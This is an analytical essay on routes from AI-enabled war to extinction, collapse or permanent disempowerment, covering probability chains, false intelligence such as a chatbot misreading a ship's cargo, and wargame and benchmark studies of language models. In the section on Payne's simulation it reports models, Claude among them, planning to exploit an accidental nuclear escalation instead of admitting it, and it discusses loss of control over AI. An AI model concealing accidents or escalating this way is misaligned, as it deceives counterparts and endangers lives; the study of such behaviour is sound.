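# From AI-enabled war to human extinction: how intermediate catastrophes could lead to existential outcomes

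## The outcomes between war and extinction

An AI-enabled war is an armed conflict between states in which artificial intelligence (AI) shapes military intelligence, decisions, weapons or the motive for fighting. Such a war could end after a few days with a few thousand dead. It could also kill a large part of the world's population, bring down the institutions that feed the rest, or contribute to human extinction. These outcomes differ in kind as well as in size, and an argument that AI makes one of them more likely may apply only weakly to the others.

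Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes three ways AI could make war more likely or more destructive. Faster weapons development, and a belief that the leader in AI will take everything, could make rival powers more willing to fight. New weapons could make an all-out war deadlier than a nuclear one. Automated systems could also cause a conflict to escalate unintentionally, either by miscalculating or by weakening the fear of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other.

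Researchers disagree about whether most of the danger lies in the war itself, in its aftermath, or in AI systems that slip out of human control while governments are distracted by the fighting. This disagreement is hard to follow without fixed terms, because writers use "catastrophe" for anything from a few million deaths to human extinction.

### From a limited war to extinction

A limited war, in which both sides hold back from using some of their weapons or attacking some targets, is at the mild end of the range. India and Pakistan fought one in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. It killed on the order of a thousand soldiers, and neither government used nuclear weapons.

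By the usual estimates, the First World War killed 15 to 20 million people, about 1% of humanity, and the Second killed 70 to 85 million, about 3%. Industrial society survived both. Within a generation of 1945, most of the countries that had fought were richer than before the war.

A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity. Forecasters often put the threshold at 10% within a few years, which today means more than 800 million deaths, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses about the same figure for "catastrophic" risks and adds that recovery remains possible. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues instead reserve "global catastrophic risk" for a loss of 25% of the population together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, and call the 10% version "decimation". They chose 10% to mark a loss that has a precedent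 and 25% to mark one that does not, and they concede that both thresholds are partly arbitrary.

Some definitions require far fewer deaths. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts several million deaths as catastrophic. An essay on terminology, *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, adopts a loose rule from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, under which 10 million deaths would qualify but 10,000 would not. Both world wars were global catastrophes by that rule but not by the 10% rule. Two people who give a probability for "global catastrophe" may therefore mean events whose death tolls differ by a factor of eighty.

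The Black Death is probably the nearest historical case to the 10% line. It killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, and very rough estimates put its toll at around a tenth of the world's population. Europe's monarchies, courts, church and universities survived it.

Civilisational collapse is a more severe outcome, in which most of the world loses the institutions and industry that support the present population. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* defines the collapse of a society as a steep decline in its capacity to provide essentials such as food, housing and security. Such a definition needs both a quantity that falls and a threshold below which basic functions fail, but people who argue about collapse often leave out the threshold. Kemp and colleagues require state failure or political fragmentation along with a fairly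 rapid and lasting loss of capital. The standard example of a regional collapse is the Western Roman Empire in the fifth century. No global collapse has ever happened, so all evidence about one is indirect.

In an unrecoverable collapse, the survivors never regain the capacity for a civilisation like today's or better. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, after which advanced technological civilisation never re-emerges.

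Extinction is the death of every human being. A catastrophe that killed billions would still fall short of it, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out, and so would one that left a remnant too small or too sick to reproduce, at least until its last member died. Anyone who predicts extinction has to account for the people who are hardest to reach, such as islanders and subsistence farmers who depend little on industry. (How much worse the final step is than a near miss is a moral question, and philosophers divide on it.)

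Permanent disempowerment is also on the list, though it has no obvious place in the order. Humans survive but permanently lose any real influence over their future. The cause that researchers discuss most is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Definitions of the term differ on whether people could later regain control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares the two definitions with the broadest expert backing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is irreversible, whereas the International AI Safety Report describes a loss with no clear path back. The difference matters for war because armies could lose control of AI systems for a month, suffer terrible harm, and then regain control.

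An existential catastrophe is extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent disempowerment. An intermediate catastrophe is a global catastrophe, or a large war that falls short of a global catastrophe, that humanity survives and that may change what happens next.

### Why a death toll cannot rank these outcomes

A war that killed half of everyone alive would be by far the worst event in history, but it would leave about four billion people, as many as lived in the mid-1970s. If enough farmland, knowledge and organisation survived, their descendants might rebuild, in which case the war would not be an existential catastrophe. If a group that controlled very capable AI instead seized power everywhere at once and made sure nobody could ever remove it, the takeover would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed only a few thousand people, perhaps a millionth as many as the war.

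Greaves uses a permanent totalitarian takeover to show that a definition based on extinction leaves out cases that analysts care about just as much. The essay on Venn diagrams adds what the philosopher Toby Ord calls "desired dystopias", futures that most people living at the time want. Ord's examples include a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion and one in which people replace themselves with machines that cannot feel. Such a world need not involve early deaths, and its inhabitants might never notice that anything had gone wrong. On this view, some existential catastrophes are not global catastrophes. This seems compatible with Chin's classification of existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, because Chin's "catastrophic" also covers severe disruption of the global political order, which would presumably include a bloodless takeover.

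Stix and colleagues place loss-of-control scenarios on two axes: severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They plotted 12 scenarios from the literature, using economic damage as a proxy for severity, and drew three bands. "Deviation" is harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control is great damage that they can contain with great difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is maximal and permanent harm, such as extinction. The scheme is useful for events such as a runaway cyberweapon, but it does not cover the harder case of human disempowerment, which the report leaves out of scope as too uncertain.

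Sienicki and Sienicki instead use three dimensions: whether humans survive, whether they keep enough civilisational capacity, and whether they keep meaningful influence. A future can score well on two and still fail on the third. They acknowledge that their measure of influence does not specify how people share it. By that measure, humanity would still have influence under a permanent human dictatorship, because one human would. Greaves would count such a dictatorship as an existential catastrophe if most people lived in misery under it, and it seems perverse to define disempowerment so as to exclude it.

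Permanence is also hard to judge at the time. Greaves imagines an observer just after an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover that looks certain to last. The observer would naturally call it an existential catastrophe, but if the regime fell after 40 years, it would never have been one under a definition based on actual outcomes. Collapse raises the same problem, since survivors who have not rebuilt after two centuries may rebuild in the third. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a low estimate of the chance of recovery does not show that recovery is impossible.

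### The chain of conditional probabilities

For the outcomes that do follow one another, the usual tool is a chain of conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another has happened, and a vertical bar stands for "given":

P(extinction by this chain) = P(war) × P(global catastrophe | war) × P(collapse | global catastrophe) × P(extinction | collapse)

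Strictly, every term after the first is conditional on all the earlier stages. The third, for example, is the chance that a global catastrophe caused by a war leads to collapse. That chance might be quite different for other catastrophes, such as a natural pandemic.

The following numbers are pure invention and serve only to show the arithmetic. Picture 10,000 possible versions of the coming century.

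| Stage | Invented chance, given the stage before | Futures out of 10,000 that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| War between great powers | 20% | 2,000 |
| Global catastrophe | 10% | 200 |
| Civilisational collapse | 20% | 40 |
| Extinction | 5% | 2 |

In this estimate, war has a one-in-five chance of happening, and extinction through this chain of events has a one-in-5,000 chance. Extinction is therefore a thousand times less likely than war, although no single step between them looks especially reassuring.

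Now suppose new research convinces everyone that AI will double the chance of war, to 40%. The figure in the last row would double too, but only if the extra wars resemble the original ones. If all 2,000 extra wars are accidental border clashes that end within a week, then 4,000 futures contain a war, 200 still contain a global catastrophe, and 2 still end in extinction. The new research covers only how wars start. Climate scientists and agronomists would have to work out whether crops would fail afterwards and whether survivors could farm without fuel.

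Preventing wars can also raise the chance that a war, if one occurs, becomes a global catastrophe. Suppose a hotline between capitals prevents half of the original 2,000 wars, including 50 of the 200 that would have become global catastrophes. The chance of global catastrophe given war rises from 10% to 15%, because the hotline mostly stopped mild wars, but the overall chance of global catastrophe falls from 2% to 1.5%. Someone who looked only at the conditional figure would conclude that the hotline had made things worse. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against the same mistake with the odds of recovery after a catastrophe, which can fall even as the total risk falls.

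The chain can also make the risk look too low. People tend to estimate each link by imagining a typical case, but the cases that get far along the chain are not typical. A war that has led to collapse was probably unusually destructive, perhaps involving engineered diseases, and the last row has to give the chance of extinction in those conditions. The chain also omits any war that kills everyone without a separate stage of collapse, so even with perfect inputs, the product is only a lower bound on the extinction risk from war.

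Martin's survey gives each scenario one score for plausibility and another for severity, meaning how likely it would be to cause an existential catastrophe if it happened. The two scores can differ widely. Martin rates gradual social decay under AI as highly plausible but only low to moderate in severity, stable world totalitarianism as implausible but moderate to high in severity, and war as moderately plausible and high in severity. Martin therefore ranks war as the biggest threat among the disasters that human decisions could cause with AI. The scores are based on intuition, as Martin acknowledges, so the ranking deserves little weight. Scoring plausibility and severity separately is more valuable because it helps identify risk factors, which are conditions that raise the chance of existential catastrophe without being one. A scenario that is likely but seldom fatal to humanity by itself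 can still be a risk factor.

### The pathway-and-barrier approach

Chin complains that most writing about extinction from AI is vague and doesn't explain step by step how present systems could lead to it. Chin proposes identifying a hazard, an event and a consequence for each risk and mapping the causal links between them. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass death.

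Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, carry the same idea past the point of mass death. They start from three endpoints: human extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent human disempowerment. Their pathway-and-barrier approach then asks an analyst to lay out every transition that would have to occur on the way to one of these and, for each transition, to identify what could make it happen and what could block it. For disasters that pass through a catastrophe, their illustrative pathway runs as follows:

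1. A hazardous process involving AI begins.
2. It has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread on a large scale.
4. Attempts to intervene fail.
5. A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation follows.
6. Efforts to preserve what is left, or to recover, fail.
7. Humanity reaches one of the three endpoints.

Each transition needs its own argument and evidence. The third step, from local damage to wide damage, has decent support from network models in which failures cascade between interdependent systems, such as a power grid and the communications that run it. In those models, the coupled system is more fragile than its parts. Applying them to a particular country would require knowing its actual dependencies and backups, and the models don't cover whether people could rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki sort claims by distance from observation, starting with observed mechanisms, then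 plausible extrapolations, then existential outcomes. Most of what anyone can measure belongs to the first category.

The approach gives disempowerment a separate pathway because it may occur without a disaster or any deaths. Institutions hand consequential decisions to AI systems, and people gradually lose the practical ability to challenge or reverse those decisions, until they have no realistic way to take back control.

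To keep both kinds of pathway in view, the paper splits the total probability in two:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without catastrophe)

Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints once a catastrophe has happened. Suppose that, of the 200 invented futures that contain a global catastrophe, 2 end in extinction, 5 in unrecoverable collapse and 3 in permanent disempowerment. Then Q is 190 out of 200, or 95%, and the first term is 2% × 5%, or 10 futures in 10,000. If another 30 futures reach permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe, the total is 40, and three quarters of those involve no mass death. An analyst who studied only wars would miss most of the existential risk in this example. With different numbers, the same analyst could miss almost none of it, and the formula doesn't show which numbers are correct.

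Sienicki and Sienicki explicitly offer no estimates. Their method is good at exposing missing steps, but it is less help in judging how much a missing step should count. A sceptic can misuse it to dismiss a pathway because the account of it is incomplete, but nobody had a complete, well-evidenced account of the path to the First World War in 1913 either. A gap in the argument for a pathway is a reason for uncertainty, but it is weak evidence that the pathway is closed, especially when several barriers depend on the same power supply, institutions or assumptions and could fail together.

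### Four routes from war to existential catastrophe

The four-link chain describes one way in which a war could end in existential catastrophe. Counting that one, there are four main routes, and a single war could set off more than one of them:

- A war kills everyone directly, through its weapons or through what they do to climate, food and disease.
- A war causes a civilisational collapse, and the survivors dwindle until none are left.
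- A war leaves humanity alive but weakened, and a second blow, such as an engineered pandemic or another war, does what the first could not.
- A war leads to loss of control over AI, for instance because commanders under pressure hand decisions to systems that nobody can later overrule, and humanity ends up permanently disempowered or extinct.

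## How AI could cause escalation by mistake

All four routes start with a war, which governments can start or widen without meaning to. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and strategists distinguish accidental from inadvertent escalation.

Accidental escalation begins with an event that nobody ordered. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan during routine maintenance. Both countries have nuclear weapons, but the missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan only protested.

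Inadvertent escalation begins when someone orders an act without foreseeing its effect on the adversary. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the submarine's captain thought war might have begun and wanted to fire the torpedo, but another officer talked him out of it.

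AI could contribute to both accidental and inadvertent escalation. Escalation would be accidental if a software fault made an autonomous drone attack a border post. It would be inadvertent if planning software recommended bombing a radar and a general approved the strike without knowing that the enemy also used the radar to watch for nuclear attack. The enemy might then fear for its second-strike capability.

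Many of the cases that worry people don't fit the definitions of accidental or inadvertent escalation well. A leader who launches missiles because a screen shows an attack that isn't happening intends the launch and knows what it will do, but is wrong about the facts. Safety switches prevent accidents and hotlines help with inadvertent escalation, but neither does much when a leader sincerely believes something false. Catching that mistake requires someone to check the evidence.

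### From a wrong output to an armed response

The simplest way AI could mislead a government is by giving it false intelligence. Analysts use language models to sort and summarise more material than people could read. The models sometimes produce statements that nothing in the material supports, called hallucinations, which read as fluently as the true ones. Other AI systems can mislabel a truck in a satellite image as a missile launcher. An adversary can also plant forged material for any of these systems to pick up.

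A false report does harm only if people act on it before somebody finds the error, so it matters how long they have to check. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast takes much less. AI could give leaders more time to decide by speeding up the analysis. But if it also lets one side plan and strike faster, the other side has less time to check what it sees. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites James Johnson's argument that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling that nuclear stability depends on.

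Faster analysis also produces more decisions to check. *Apologies to Caligula*, an opinion column in Common Dreams, describes a Bloomberg News investigation of the missile strikes that killed 156 people at a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. According to the column, Bloomberg found that the Pentagon had relied too heavily on Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, and on outdated information about the site. Planners were rushing to identify about 1,000 targets in the first hours of the war and had little time to double-check them. The American government has not taken responsibility for the strikes, and a column's summary of another outlet's reporting is weak evidence, so the case is better as an illustration than as proof.

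People may also trust a machine too much, accepting its output even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. The army had trained the operators to trust the software, and they had very little time to decide.

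Automated systems can also drive each other to extremes even when each one works as designed. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon let software set the price of a biology book about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, while the other program set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and the book's price passed $23 million before a person stepped in.

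Two armies could get into a similar loop if each one's software kept setting its alert level slightly above the other's. No well-documented military crisis has started this way, so the argument relies on analogies with markets. The analogy also fails for the most serious errors, because a seller can correct an absurd price the next morning, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

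### The Chinese cargo ship

The best-known recent case of false intelligence from a chatbot comes from the US-Iran war in spring 2026. CNN first reported it on 18 September, and *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relayed the story to the shipping industry the same day.

Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that an analyst in a special operations command used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts linked to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Officials who received the report treated it as regular intelligence. The military began to prepare an interception, with aircraft already in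 the air and armed personnel getting ready to board.

Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely and discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. They called off the boarding before any action on the water, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The analyst and the commanders who acted on the report had already missed the error. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through earlier, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced a false interpretation.

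The story rests on CNN's unnamed sources. Four of them said that the military had moved towards an interception, and two described the boarding preparations. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific, which had supplied the information about the manifest, did not respond to CNN. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Retellings have also exaggerated the story, and TechRadar's headline described the supposed weapon parts as "nuclear arms on board". Four sources are decent evidence that something like this happened, but weaker evidence of how close the military came to boarding the ship, and they could not know how China would have responded.

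One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", and Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, presents the episode as a real doomsday scenario that the technology industry is ignoring in favour of imaginary ones. That seems too strong, because a war would have needed several more steps:

1. The boarding goes ahead.
2. Somebody dies, or China's government decides that it cannot let the boarding pass.
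3. China answers with force instead of a protest.
4. The United States strikes back, and neither government finds a way to stop.

A nuclear war would have needed at least one further decision, to use a nuclear weapon.

Earlier incidents suggest that the third step is the hard one. In 1993, the United States accused the Chinese ship *Yinhe* of carrying chemical weapon ingredients to Iran. After a standoff of several weeks, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of faulty targeting information and killed three Chinese citizens. In 2001, a Chinese fighter pilot died after colliding with an American spy plane. China protested furiously each time but did not fight. But it was much weaker then, and none of these incidents happened during a major American war with one of China's main oil suppliers.

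The Maritime Executive makes the more modest judgement that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident, and that such a mistake could have led to a broader conflict in the wrong circumstances.

How often such errors might occur is more worrying. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the American military has no joint standard for catching them. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used the department's GenAI.mil service within five months, entering tens of millions of prompts. Most of those prompts surely had nothing to do with targets, but if one in a million led to a dangerous error, there would have been dozens of such errors.

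### What an alarm is worth

An alarm about a nuclear attack is harder to judge than a report about cargo, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that an attack is under way at any given check. A warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in only 0.1% of the checks when there is no attack.

Now picture 10 million checks. About 100 of them coincide with a real attack, and the system detects 99 of those. In the other 9,999,900, it gives about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm is therefore real in 99 cases out of roughly 10,100, or about 1% of the time. The same result follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

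P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

The alarm is strong evidence of an attack. It raises the estimated probability almost a thousandfold, but from a very low base. A commander who hears that the system is "99% accurate" and concludes that an attack is 99% likely overestimates the probability by a factor of a hundred.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter:

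| Assumption changed | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The system detects every real attack | 1% |
| False alarms are ten times rarer | 9% |
| In a crisis, the prior chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| A second, independent system of the same quality also gives an alarm | 91% |

Better detection does little to prevent escalation by mistake. A lower false-alarm rate helps much more, and independent confirmation helps most. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. He was right. The system had probably misidentified sunlight on high clouds as launches.

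The last row of the table applies only if the warning systems are independent. If two systems share the same software or training data, a fault that causes a false alarm in one may well cause a false alarm in the other, so the second alarm adds little evidence. In the ship case, the analyst's second use of AI made the claim look like finished intelligence without adding any evidence for it.

In the crisis row, war already seems likely, so a leader can reasonably take an alarm more seriously, but this is also when a false alarm is most dangerous. Different errors also affect the chain of conditional probabilities differently. A wrongly boarded ship would mostly add to the chance of war, and many of the extra wars might be small. A leader who launched nuclear weapons in response to a false alarm would go from peace to a possible global catastrophe in a single step.

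### Language models in simulated crises

Nobody can observe how AI behaves in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers use simulated ones. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier wargame studies, which found that most language models escalated, in rare cases to using nuclear weapons, and that some were more aggressive than human experts.

Payne, of King's College London, had AI models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. In every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private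 action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each option a score but did not show the models the scores. Nuclear signalling begins at 125, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target is 450, and all-out nuclear war is 1,000.

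Press accounts disagree on what the study's 95% figure measures. The paper uses it both for the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals and for the share in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Both can be true, since each share would be 20 of the 21 games. The one game without nuclear use was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which never went beyond signalling. Neither share measures how many games ended in all-out nuclear war, which models reached only three times.

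The figure for tactical use may also be a little too high. Payne counts every action at 450 or above as use, but two of the options above that line are threats to destroy cities, which a model could make without firing anything. Payne reports three such threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so up to three of the 20 games might not belong in the count.

The simulation's own rules caused the accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or higher, the program had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation, of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher on the escalation ladder. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, but this is little evidence about how AI behaves. With a 10% chance per move, 20 nuclear-level moves have an 88% chance of producing at least one accident, whether a person or an AI chooses them.

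Accidents also caused two of the three all-out attacks. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, but the program raised both to the maximum. Gemini chose the third attack deliberately. Some of the paper's footnotes describe the two accidental attacks as GPT-5.2's choice.

When a model's side had an accident, the model knew about it, but its opponent saw only the action. The model could have admitted the accident in a public statement, but sometimes it planned to exploit the confusion instead. Claude, for example, reasoned that its opponent's ignorance could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move. An accident can therefore lead to further, intentional escalation, and a human government might also be tempted to exploit the confusion.

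No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, which Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The game's rules may explain this. In each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities also counted for much less until somebody had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the models were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. These rules give a player who wants to win good reason to escalate, so the results can't show how often the same models would escalate if a nuclear war harmed anything they were told to care about.

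GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The deadline raised the stakes, because a side that was behind at the end had no later turn in which to recover. It did not require the models to think faster, so the result is weak evidence about time pressure in a real crisis. Payne also concedes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the study cannot fully separate their effects. The percentages are rough because there were only 21 games, and newer models have since replaced the ones that played.

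In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI published their benchmark, which has far more data and a much simpler task. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation and the rest arms control, the spread of nuclear weapons and efforts to prevent it. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and added sentences to raise the pressure, which gave 9,514 prompts. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models and collected about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend either no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers shuffled the order of these options every time.

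The models recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of the escalation responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of responses, depending on the model. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the share of nuclear answers for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The choice of country had a larger effect. Averaged across the models, 31% of responses included a nuclear threat or nuclear use when North Korea was making the decision, compared with 10% when the United States was. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, which the benchmark cannot separate from bias.

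The most important result for escalation by mistake is that the models often answered the same prompt differently from one run to the next. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear answer in others, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 that share was 42%. A staff officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice.

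Nuclear use occurred in 95% of games in Payne's tournament but in under 2% of answers in the other study, partly because each game involved many decisions. A game had about 16 turns, or about 31 moves by the two sides together. If each move had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, almost half of all games would include one. The scoring and the hostile opponent probably explain much of the remaining gap. A low rate per decision is therefore less reassuring if a crisis involves many decisions, although real decisions are not independent and one refusal to escalate can end a crisis.

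Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their results do not show whether the models are more or less dangerous than people. Their fixed options also did not let the models ask for more information, which is what officials needed in the case of the Chinese ship.

### Objections from human control and better warning

Simulations in which a model plays a president are relevant because models may write the assessments and draft the options that reach a commander. Payne acknowledges that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues explicitly reject the idea. Neither study tested whether human decision-makers would follow a model's advice, and a general might well dismiss a chatbot that recommended a nuclear threat. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about the chance of war, but better evidence that a model's restraint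 in one setting may not carry over to another.

People also keep the authority to launch. According to Jensen and colleagues, all the nuclear-armed states except North Korea and Israel, seven of the nine, have promised in varying terms to leave decisions about nuclear use to people. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) cites a 2025 report in which researchers at RAND, a research organisation, concluded that strict safeguards in command and control systems currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons. They added that this could change if governments built AI models into the chain of decisions, or if AI gained unauthorised access.

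These safeguards make it very unlikely that a chatbot's error could launch a missile directly, but they do less to prevent an error from persuading a person to launch one. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could contribute to a nuclear war by amplifying the blind spots in human thinking, speeding up escalation and overwhelming decision-makers with information during a crisis. A president could then give the launch order personally, as the pledges require, because of a false understanding of the situation that AI had helped create.

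The ship case supports Slovic and Lin up to a point. People were in charge throughout, and they still prepared to board a ship based on a chatbot's output. But people also stopped the operation, as Petrov caught a false alarm in 1983, so human control helped. How much it would help in a nuclear crisis depends on whether the people in charge have time to ask questions and evidence from a source other than the system that raised the alarm. A cargo ship moves slowly enough to allow a second look, whereas a president who believes that missiles are in flight would have only minutes to decide.

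Governments may also find reasons to loosen human control. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they leave less to human choice. A state could therefore see an advantage in automation, even if it made a false alarm more dangerous. The pledges also cover only nuclear use, so a government could keep them while automating its intelligence, its conventional weapons and much of its early warning.

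AI could also make mistakes rarer. Software that compared radar, satellite and seismic data could reject alarms that only one sensor supported. If it reduced false alarms tenfold, an alarm in the earlier example would be real 9% of the time instead of 1%, and leaders would face far fewer alarms. Faster analysis could also give leaders more time to think. Software that searched satellite images for missile launchers could help states verify arms-control agreements, and states would have less reason to fear an attack if they could see that their rivals were not preparing one.

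These benefits are plausible, and an assessment of AI's risks is incomplete unless it includes the old errors AI would prevent. But nobody can measure the false-alarm rate in the situations where it matters most. Engineers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack on which to train or test a warning system, and the worst false alarms tend to come from conditions that nobody thought to include, such as the sunlight that triggered the Soviet satellites' false alarm. Officers would also come to place great trust in a system that performed perfectly for ten years, and one in Petrov's position might find it much harder to disbelieve its warning.

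## Why a state might start a war over AI

A government can also start a war on purpose, with accurate information about its rival. But fighting destroys lives and wealth, so two states that agree on who would probably win could both be better off dividing the stakes in proportion to their chances of winning. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gave two reasons why rational governments may fail to reach such a deal. Each government has private information about its own strength and resolve, and an incentive to bluff about both. Governments also face a commitment problem, because nobody can force a state to keep its promises. A state therefore has little reason to accept a deal that its rival will later have the power and a motive to break.

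*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both reasons to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks. It treats the commitment problem as the greater danger. A state close to building such a system could promise, even sincerely, never to use it against its rivals' interests, but the rivals would have no way to enforce the promise.

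### The commitment problem

A preventive war is a war that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion. This can happen even when both governments understand each other's motives perfectly.

Fearon's main example is 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, partly because a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and endanger Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. This fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though Fearon doesn't claim that it caused the First World War by itself.

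A simple version of his model shows how strong the incentive can be. Two states, a front-runner in AI and a laggard, divide stakes worth 1 in every period. The front-runner makes a demand, and the laggard either accepts it or fights. The winner of a war takes all the stakes permanently. Each side has a 50% chance of winning today, but next period a breakthrough will raise the front-runner's chance to 80%. A war lowers the laggard's payoff by the equivalent of 0.1 per period. The discount factor is 0.9, so a gain next period counts for 90% of the same gain today, and an income of 1 per period forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

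If the laggard fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per period, which is worth 4.0 in total.

If the laggard waits, the front-runner can offer it at most everything today, which is worth 1. After the breakthrough, a war would bring the laggard only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 per period, so the front-runner has no reason to offer more than that. Those later payoffs are worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9 today, so waiting is worth at most 1.9 in total.

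Fighting is therefore worth more than twice as much as waiting. Both sides would prefer a permanent even split, worth 5.0 to each, over war. But they can't secure one because the front-runner would demand more as soon as it could.

Fearon's general condition for a preventive attack is

δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)²

where δ is the discount factor, p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, and C is the one-off cost of war to the declining state (here 1, the same as 0.1 per period for ever). In the example, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.01. A breakthrough that raised the front-runner's chance from 50% to only 57% would be enough.

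The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the front-runner's chance rose from 50% to 80% in ten equal steps, one per period, the laggard would never gain by attacking, because concessions in each period could make up for the three percentage points it was about to lose. Powell (2006) traces Fearon's different commitment problems to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

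If the front-runner has nuclear weapons, and retaliation would raise the laggard's losses from war to 1 per period, fighting brings the laggard 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 per period, or −5.0 in total. Waiting is still worth 1.0, even if the front-runner takes everything from the next period onwards, so the laggard has no incentive to attack.

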